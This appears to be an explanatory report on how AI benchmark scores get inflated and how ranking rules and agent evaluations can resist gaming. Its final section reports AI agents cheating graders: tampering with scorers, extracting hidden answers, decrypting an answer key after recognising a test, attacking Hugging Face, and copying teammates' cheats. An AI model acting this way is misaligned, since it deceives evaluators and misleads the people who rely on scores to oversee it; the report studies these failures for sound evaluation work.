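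Developers have many benchmarks to choose from when they announce a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions.

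These figures show that a customer comparing two announcements will often find few tests in common. They don't show how often developers hid bad results, because models that produce images or sound need different tests from models that write code, and developers may have published further scores in technical documents, which the researchers left out. Comparing a developer's announcement with its previous one also helps, since a benchmark dropped without comment may be one on which the new model did badly.

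Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface a tester uses to reach the model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.

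The scoring rule can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, at first failed to recognise some multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that once the company accepted them, Llama 4 Scout, a smaller relative of Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 on its overall index with no change to the model.

A developer has good reason to use a scaffold that suits its model, because customers will probably do the same. But it is unfair to compare the resulting score with a rival's score from a plainer scaffold. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what they can do, and anyone who publishes a score should say which approach they took. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example of disclosure. It lists the tools and the limits on run length, and explains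 why Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks. It also warns that Epoch's scaffold upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so a later score from Epoch can look like progress when only the scaffold has changed.

Small leads often mean nothing. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings and got averages between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has so few questions that chance alone could explain that range. In the launch figures that Kahn reports for Muse Spark, two rivals scored 92.7% and 92.8% on the same benchmark, a gap smaller than the half a percentage point that one question is worth.

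### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can become unreliable even if nobody tries to game it. In each SWE-bench Verified task, the model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having engineers screen a larger collection, and its scores became standard in launch announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. It had found two separate faults, which push scores in opposite directions.

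Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, while its tests covered three. OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because they were difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were found to be faulty, and some that OpenAI didn't examine may also be faulty.

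Contamination, where a model has already seen the test tasks, makes scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official repair from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the task and the repair from little more than the task's identification number. The three models came from different companies, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

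The two faults also compound each other. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, a model that has seen the original fix has a large advantage over one that has only diagnosed the bug. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software.

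Scores kept rising. By April 2026 the best had reached 93.9%, according to a Hacker News comment by one of the benchmark's creators. That leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but on tasks like these a higher score is at least as likely to come from memory as from better programming.

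Dropping a benchmark is a choice about what to report, and OpenAI competes with the developers whose scores it was discounting. However, its examples are public, and its own model is among the contaminated ones. It also examined SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

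Even a sound test may check less than a customer needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of software projects in the SWE-bench benchmark to review solutions written by AI models. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

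### A checklist for reading a published score

1. **Which model earned the score?** Compare its full name with the name of the product. Words such as "experimental" or "custom" call for a test of the released version.
2. **How many versions or runs did the developer try?** The best of several scores is probably too high. If a rating is still preliminary, wait for the votes that come in after release.
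3. **Who ran the test, and how?** Look for the scaffold, the tools, the limits and any tasks left out, and check that rival models had the same conditions.
4. **Which results are missing?** Compare the table with the developer's last announcement and with its rivals' tables.
5. **Could the model have seen the answers?** Find out whether the questions or their solutions were public before training ended, and whether the overlap check looked for paraphrases as well as exact matches.
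6. **Does the lead survive a change of format?** If it disappears when the same questions come without lettered options, the model has probably learned the format.
7. **Is the lead larger than the error?** Work out how many questions it amounts to, then look for an audit showing how many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

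## Ranking rules that make gaming pay less

The people who run a ranking control how developers prepare models for the test, who sees the questions and what developers must disclose. They can therefore change the conditions under which developers earn a score, whereas a reader who doubts a published score can only discount it. Customers and investors decide what first place is worth, so the ranking's operators have little say over that.

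### The same training for every model

The train-before-test protocol, which newer work calls tune-before-test, gives every model the same practice before scoring. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask whether announcing the protocol in advance would also stop developers from training for the test.

In their model, a score is v(θ, e). Here θ is the model's general quality, which developers know and the operator of the ranking does not, and e is the amount of training aimed at this benchmark. The operator first announces an amount of common training, Δ, which is zero in an ordinary ranking. Each developer i then adds some amount eᵢ of its own, so that its model scores v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ). The developer's net gain is

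Uᵢ = R(rankᵢ) − c(eᵢ),

where R is the reward for its place and c is the cost of the extra training.

Chen and colleagues assume that the better of two models scores higher after equal training, and that each further unit of training raises the score by less than the one before, until the score levels off. They also assume that the extra training a weaker model needs to reach the same score as a better one does not shrink as that score rises.

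Suppose that nobody trains beyond the common amount. The developer in place r could pass the model directly above it with some minimum of extra training, qᵣ(Δ). It has no reason to do so if

c(qᵣ(Δ)) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ,

which means that overtaking costs at least as much as the better place is worth. If this holds for every place below the first, all the developers can leave their models alone, and the ranking shows true quality.

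If this condition fails for even one place, the competition has no stable outcome in pure strategies, where each developer settles on one fixed amount of training. The proof first shows that any stable outcome must rank the models by quality, because a better model can always win back a place for less than the weaker one paid to take it. The developer in last place then gains nothing from its extra training, so it stops. The developer above it can now keep its place without extra training, so it stops too, and so on up to the top. The only possible stable outcome therefore has no extra training, but then some developer can profitably overtake another.

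An invented example shows how the competition repeats in a cycle. Developer A's model starts ahead of B's by the amount that 2 units of training would add, and first place is worth 10 units more than second. If neither trains, B spends slightly more than 2 units and takes first place. A adds a little training to retake it, B adds more, and so on until A has spent 8 units. To retake first place, B would then have to spend more than the 10 units it would gain, so it stops training. A no longer needs its 8 units and stops too, and B can start again.

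The proof that a stable competition ranks models correctly does not cover developers who vary their training unpredictably, and the example shows that the finding doesn't extend to them. The competition there is stable when B skips the extra training a fifth of the time and otherwise picks any amount between 2 and 10 units with equal probability, while A also skips it a fifth of the time and otherwise picks any amount up to 8. Neither developer can do better by changing its strategy, yet B finishes first 48% of the time with the worse model.

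Common training helps because practice has diminishing returns. Once every model has had most of the benefit, a developer needs much more practice to gain another point. Gaming distorts rankings most where models score almost the same, since a tiny gain then changes the order. Scores are this close on old benchmarks that nearly every model passes and on new ones that nearly every model fails.

### How much common training is enough

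Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, on Winogrande, a benchmark that asks which noun a pronoun refers to. They then fitted a curve to each model's scores and calculated how much extra training would let one model overtake the next in the ranking. If the models were not first given the same training, about 18 steps would be enough. If every model first received the same 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668 more, or about three million examples.

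The direction of this result is credible, since the measured scores did level off. The second figure is much less reliable, because it comes from extending the curves to nearly 130 times the length of the longest training run. The curves are almost flat at that length, so a small error in where one levels off would change the figure greatly.

Chen and colleagues used model size as the experiment's measure of true quality. That is reasonable within one family of models with similar earlier training, but each of these models is at least twice as large as the next one down. On HellaSwag, one of eight other benchmarks they tried, further training could not make a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so nobody would have had a reason to game the ranking even without the protocol. Chen and colleagues accept that rival models in a real ranking will be closer in quality.

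Closer rivals need more common training. Chen and colleagues estimate the amount, up to a constant factor, as (ρ/q)^γ, where ρ is the value of the higher rank, measured in training steps, q is the number of steps needed to overtake without the protocol, and γ is how fast the weaker model learns relative to the stronger one. For the hardest pair in their experiment, q was about 13.7 and γ about 0.33. If the higher rank is worth 1,000 steps, four steps of common training are enough for that pair.

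That small number depends heavily on γ:

| Value of the better place | Common steps if γ = 0.33 | Common steps if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 | 73 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 40 | 73,000 |

Two leading models from rival companies probably learn at similar speeds, so their case is closer to the right-hand column. An operator should therefore measure how fast the top models improve on its own benchmark before choosing an amount.

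The larger practical obstacle is access, because the operator can't train a model without either its weights (the full set of its parameters) or a training service run by its developer. A ranking of downloadable models could adopt the protocol now. Chen and colleagues used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For closed models, the operator would depend on the same developers whose gaming it is trying to prevent.

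The operator also needs practice questions that resemble the test but aren't part of it, and these are scarce for long programming tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no separate training data. It made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree about as well as the original protocol did. The variant still changes the model, so it doesn't help with closed models.

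After common training, the score also partly reflects how well a model adapts to new training, while most customers will use the model without further training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. An operator can address it by publishing the scores from before and after the common training, so readers can see which models lose their lead.

### Secret and random questions

A ranking can also influence what developers train for by not telling them what it will test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, study this for an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to users. They write the value of a model θ to users as

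u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ),

where f(θ) is the model's score on task f and μ(f) is the task's share of what users need.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses whichever model does best on that set. Tasks outside it don't affect the choice, however important they are. Truong and colleagues prove that for any published set, a missing task could make this choice wrong for users. This is a worst-case result, and a published set that covers users' needs well may do little harm.

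Now suppose that the evaluator draws one task at random from a set the developer has never seen. The developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up. If p(f) is the weight it expects task f to have, users lose at most

4B · TV(μ, p)

compared with the best possible model. B is the largest difference that any task can show between two models, which is 100 points on a percentage scale. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between μ and p over all tasks. It is 0 when the developer's expectations match users' needs exactly, and 1 when they have nothing in common.

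The developer's choice is the best one under p, so it can fall short only where p differs from μ, and on each task it falls short by at most B. Adding this up over all tasks gives 2B · TV, which is half the published bound. Even this tighter bound is loose. If the developer misjudges 5% of the weight, the tighter bound allows a loss of 10 points and the published bound allows 20.

Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on what the developer expects to be on the test. It helps when the developer knows about important tasks that the evaluator has missed and thinks they might be included. A developer who expects another multiple-choice quiz in English will prepare for one whether or not the questions are secret.

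Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. The evaluator knew about only four of eight skills. When it chose tasks at random, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for users. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer fell well short of that result, however many tasks there were. But the simulation gives each model a fixed capacity to divide among the skills, so specialising in some always weakens others, whereas real training often improves several skills at once.

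### What repeated testing gives away

The protection weakens if the evaluator reveals k tasks in every round, as the developer learns what kinds of task to expect. After t rounds Truong and colleagues' bound on the loss is

4B · kt/(kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter to users, including those the evaluator doesn't know about.

The fraction is the weight the developer gives to the tasks it has seen. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a correct picture of users' needs and gives that picture as much weight as |F| observations. With 1,000 relevant tasks and 10 revealed per round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after 10 rounds, so the fraction is 100/1,100, or 0.09, and the bound is 0.36B.

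After 34 rounds the developer has seen 340 tasks, slightly more than a third of the total, and the bound is greater than B. The real loss can never exceed B, because no model can be more than B worse than another on any task. From this point the bound gives no information about how much protection is left, though some may well remain. With the tighter constant of 2B, the bound would be 0.18B after 10 rounds and would stay informative until the developer had seen 1,000 tasks.

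The evaluator can slow the leak by revealing fewer tasks, but that makes scores noisier. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the k that minimises

σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks and ρ is the share of the task mix that the evaluator changes each round. For pass-or-fail tasks σ is at most 0.5. With 1,000 relevant tasks and a tenth of the mix changing per round, the formula recommends about five tasks. A score based on five such tasks has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is useless for ranking similar models. The formula makes noise look harmless because it adds a squared error to an unsquared loss.

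A ranking needs hundreds of tasks, so its operator should keep most of them unpublished even after the test. Some information will still leak. To test a closed model, the operator usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, which may log them. Repeated scores also reveal something about the hidden questions, so some competitions use the Ladder method and announce a new score only if it is a clear improvement.

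### Replacing the questions

An operator can replace questions before they have time to spread, instead of keeping them secret for years. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, updates its tasks monthly from recent sources. This protects against memorised answers, but not against a model that looks them up online during the test.

New questions of the same type do much less to prevent training on the test task. If a test uses a new set of short logic puzzles each month, a developer can still train a model on other logic puzzles. Truong and colleagues therefore distinguish replacing questions from changing the mix of tasks. They recommend using evidence such as users' complaints and reviews of coverage to find what the test misses, then shifting the mix towards it. In their simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the mix stayed the same, but peaked and then fell when the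 evaluator changed 10% or 20% of it each round.

Such changes take a lot of work. Truong and colleagues counted only about 20 new sets added in five years to HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so the operator has to retest older models or stop comparing them with newer ones.

High-quality new questions are also scarce. First Proof tests AI models on previously unseen research mathematics problems. The best model solved 6 out of 10, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% could plausibly have got that score.

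Some tests need no secrecy because nobody has the answers yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Models submit proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Developers can study the problems freely, since a model that learns to solve them has achieved something useful. But the benchmark barely separates current models, because GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. A problem also stops being useful as a test once its proof is public.

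### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Outsiders can't check secret questions, so they have to trust the operator about who has seen them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how this can go wrong. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Many people learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

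Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would get only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

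Epoch also needed permission to announce OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, in response to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that brought the dispute to wider attention.

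None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was false, but a promise not to train on them doesn't rule out other uses. The post reported second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking how well a model is doing. If OpenAI used those checks to choose between model versions, the problems were no longer a held-out test for its models.

The 50 reserved problems offer better protection, but the economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. A company that has the statements can pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or write similar ones for practice. Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

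Secrecy also let errors go unnoticed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a corrected version, which fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors. Publishing problems doesn't guarantee that errors are caught quickly, though. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported them.

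An operator can keep its questions secret and still let outsiders check its work. It can have independent experts review the whole set under a confidentiality agreement, publish a random sample, and release the rest when it retires them. It should also name everyone who can see the questions or answers, and say whether they may use them to choose between models. Epoch has since adopted a fairer rule for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate set of unsolved problems. Anyone can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch promises not to give any organisation exclusive access.

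### Rules about what developers disclose

A limit on the number of private trials has to be very strict to achieve much. Testing five equally good variants instead of 27 only reduces the expected inflation of the best score from 20 points to 12.

Publishing every submission helps more. Readers can then see whether a score is the best of two or the best of 27, and they can compare identical or nearly identical entries to see how much scores vary by chance. The winner's score is still too high, but readers can correct for it.

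An operator that uses votes can remove the error by discarding the trial votes once the developer has chosen a variant. In the earlier example, with 1,000 trial votes and 2,000 later ones, counting all 3,000 left the score about 7 points too high on average. Counting only the 2,000 later votes removes that excess on average and raises the random error only from about 6 points to 8. This works only if the developer cannot withdraw a disappointing model and enter another copy, which would start the selection again with the new votes.

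Under a similar rule, the operator would list a model publicly only if readers could use exactly the same version under the same name. This would have kept Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick off the public list.

Full reporting also covers the tasks a model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of problems solved by AI "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely say how many problems their models attempted. Their benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance, gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem and reports every result. A developer therefore can't pick the problems that suit its model, or quietly spend a hundred times as much as a rival.

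Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a broader rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with:

- the results of the manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed;
- any requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions leave out;
- the steps taken to find and limit leaked answers;
- the remaining uncertainty;
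- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score is probably the most useful item. Ganhotra cites earlier research on two programming benchmarks, in which models did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, a gap that a single average hides. He also criticises OpenAI for announcing that many SWE-bench tasks were faulty without publishing its verdict on each one, so others cannot calculate a corrected score.

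Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't say how it had chosen or checked the tasks, so outsiders have no way to check the figure.

Nobody has tested whether audit trails reduce gaming, and one of Ganhotra's examples is discouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed signs of memorised answers in footnotes to their launch announcements, but kept the affected scores. A disclosure changes a developer's incentives only if readers act on it. An operator can make that more likely by ranking models on the clean subset and putting the full score in the footnote.

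### Matching the rule to the method

These rules partly conflict. A complete audit trail would reveal secret questions, and the practice material for tune-before-test gives developers a good idea of what the test will contain. Publishing the questions and full audit after the test is retired solves the first problem. The second matters less, because giving every model the same training already removes most of the benefit of preparing for that type of question.

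No single rule addresses every method of gaming. Tune-before-test, for instance, does nothing about contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will still reproduce them after training on other questions.

| Method of gaming | Most useful rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | New or secret questions | A sponsor has access, or the developer keeps the questions from earlier tests |
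| Training on the test task | Tune-before-test; for closed models, a changing mix of tasks | The operator can't train closed models, and changing the mix is slow |
| Publishing the best of many private versions | Count only votes cast after the developer has chosen; publish every submission | The developer withdraws the model and enters another copy |
| Submitting a version that readers can't use | List only released versions, under their exact names | The developer changes the product later without changing its name |
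| Choosing favourable tests or conditions | The operator runs all models on the same tasks with the same budget and reports every result | Developers still choose what to quote in their own announcements |
| Passing faulty tasks from memory | An audit trail, with the ranking based on the clean subset | Auditors miss some of the faulty tasks |

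## Scoring AI agents that cheat the grader

A ranking with secret questions and full disclosure can still be inaccurate if a model can pass a task without doing it. A model that only answers questions has few ways to cheat like this, because it can only write text for someone else to mark. An agent can also open files, run programs and often search the web. If it can reach the answers or the scoring program, it can read or change them with the same skills it needs for honest work.

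An agent can cheat the grader even when its developer wants an honest result, because training rewards whatever passes. In a ranking, passes gained by cheating lift a model above better rivals. In a test of dangerous abilities, they can make a model look more capable than it is, or less capable than it is if the evaluator counts them all as failures. A team that uses the score to guide training may keep whichever changes produce the most cheating.

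### Three weaknesses in agent tests

An agent can sometimes find the answers because the benchmark's files include the reference solutions or someone has posted them on the web. It may come across them by accident during a legitimate search, so a false pass of this kind doesn't require a plan to cheat.

Sometimes the agent can affect the scorer. The scoring program may run in an environment the agent could change, or it may rely on a report produced by the agent's own code. An AI judge has a similar weakness if it follows instructions in the work it is grading.

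Other checks only confirm that the agent submitted something, or only look for a few expected words. An agent can pass them without doing the task, and it doesn't need to look up the answers or tamper with the scorer.

Each weakness needs its own fix. Moving the scorer to another computer protects it from tampering, but a check that doesn't test an answer's content will still pass a blank answer.

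### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 Hao Wang and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reported on an agent they had built to get passing scores without doing the tasks. They ran it on eight widely used agent benchmarks, and it didn't solve a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on six of the benchmarks (rounded up in one case), about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

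The summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists seven flaws that recurred across the benchmarks. Four let the agent affect the scorer, two let inadequate work pass, and one lets the agent access the answers. The Berkeley team itself diagnosed a general failure to isolate the agent from the test.

Wang and his colleagues designed their agent to cheat, so the audit shows what is possible rather than what ordinary models do. It doesn't imply that the published scores on these benchmarks are false. But a reader can't tell from a score of 100% alone whether the agent did all the tasks or none of them.

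### How often ordinary models cheat

METR tests ordinary models on software tasks and reviews their runs for cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model raised its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

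METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. In some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated.

Published exploit rates vary widely with the model, the test and the wording of the instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found much higher rates, 50.9% for GPT-5.4 and 71.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each model running in its developer's own scaffold. A prompt that drew attention to the validity of the result cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage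 points.

The newest models seem to cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports cheating rates from Gray Swan, a security startup, of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models had rates of 10% or more. These rates come from yet another test, and a model with a low average may still cheat more on particular tasks.

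Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the company's account, says that in 11 cases the answer came from material about the benchmark. Most of these were ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that quoted the questions. In two runs, however, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answer key.

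*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one of the unusual runs used about 40.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), 38 times the median. Several agents working together reached unintended solutions in 0.87% of problems, compared with 0.24% for a single agent. A team probably reads more pages, which gives it more chances to find a leak.

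Cheating can also do harm outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents made contact with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, though they were meant to be isolated. It also found that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

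### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, and one agent's cheating can change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

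OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the gap to a sentence that only the teams had read, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had not read it. An evaluator can therefore cause some of the cheating by describing how scoring works.

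Seeing a teammate cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and the shared record nearly always labelled them as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

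These results may be partly due to agents copying each other's techniques. Even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can still see working code that gets past the faulty test. Vaid thinks approval matters too, because agents copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it as accepted.

Models also differed sharply. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also varied with the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no agent could pass the faulty test honestly, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in normal work.

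For an evaluator, shared records also make a large test less informative than it looks. If m agents share a record and their results have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 16 agents and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 16/8.5, or about two runs. Keeping runs separate solves this, but tells the evaluator nothing about how the agents behave in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see one another's graded work. A product that will run as a team needs such a test, with many separate teams.

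### Two scores for GPT-5.4

An evaluator that finds cheating has to decide how to score it. METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to complete 50% of the time. METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure.

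Under that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours, far behind Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. Counting GPT-5.4's cheats as successes would have raised its horizon to about 13 hours and put it ahead. These figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article that relays an observer's summary of METR's results, so they are less reliable than a report from METR itself.

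METR's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same problem on a larger scale:

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | not reported | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 13 hours | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of the Sol figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

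The numbers swing so widely because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The longest tasks strongly influence h, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

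Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 runs on one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks it completes 30 of 100 runs honestly, cheats in another 30 and fails the remaining 40. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate on the long tasks is 30% and the fitted horizon is 7.4 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 60% and the horizon is 30 hours, nearly twice the length of the longest task. Discarding the cheating runs leaves 30 successes in 70 runs and a horizon of 11.6 hours.

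If the evaluator closed the loophole, the agent's honest success rate on the long tasks would be between 30% and 60%, provided that reviewers had caught every cheat and the other 70 runs came out the same. An evaluator who discards the cheating runs is assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because agents have the most reason to cheat on tasks they can't do. Discarding runs can also remove the most useful evidence. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

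**A ranking** should count cheating as failure, because customers want the work done. For GPT-5.4, it should publish the 5.7-hour result with the cheating rate beside it. If two models have the same score but one also submits fake solutions, that one is less useful because somebody has to catch them.

Evaluators need both scores to inform a release decision. The lower score, which counts cheating as failure, may understate a dangerous ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it. If the danger threshold were 10 hours, GPT-5.4 would be below it on the lower score and above it on the higher one, and the evaluator should close the loophole and test again before relying on either. Cheating may itself be evidence of risk, especially if it took real hacking skill. For Sol, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that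 the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

A training team should choose between versions by their honest passes and track cheats separately. If version A passes 40 tasks honestly and cheats on 5, while version B passes 35 honestly and cheats on 20, the raw score favours B by 55 to 45. Going by that score, the team would keep the version that solves fewer tasks honestly and cheats four times as often. The 13-hour figure is still useful to the team, because the gap between it and the 5.7-hour figure shows how much the team's tests reward cheating.

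### A procedure for testing agents

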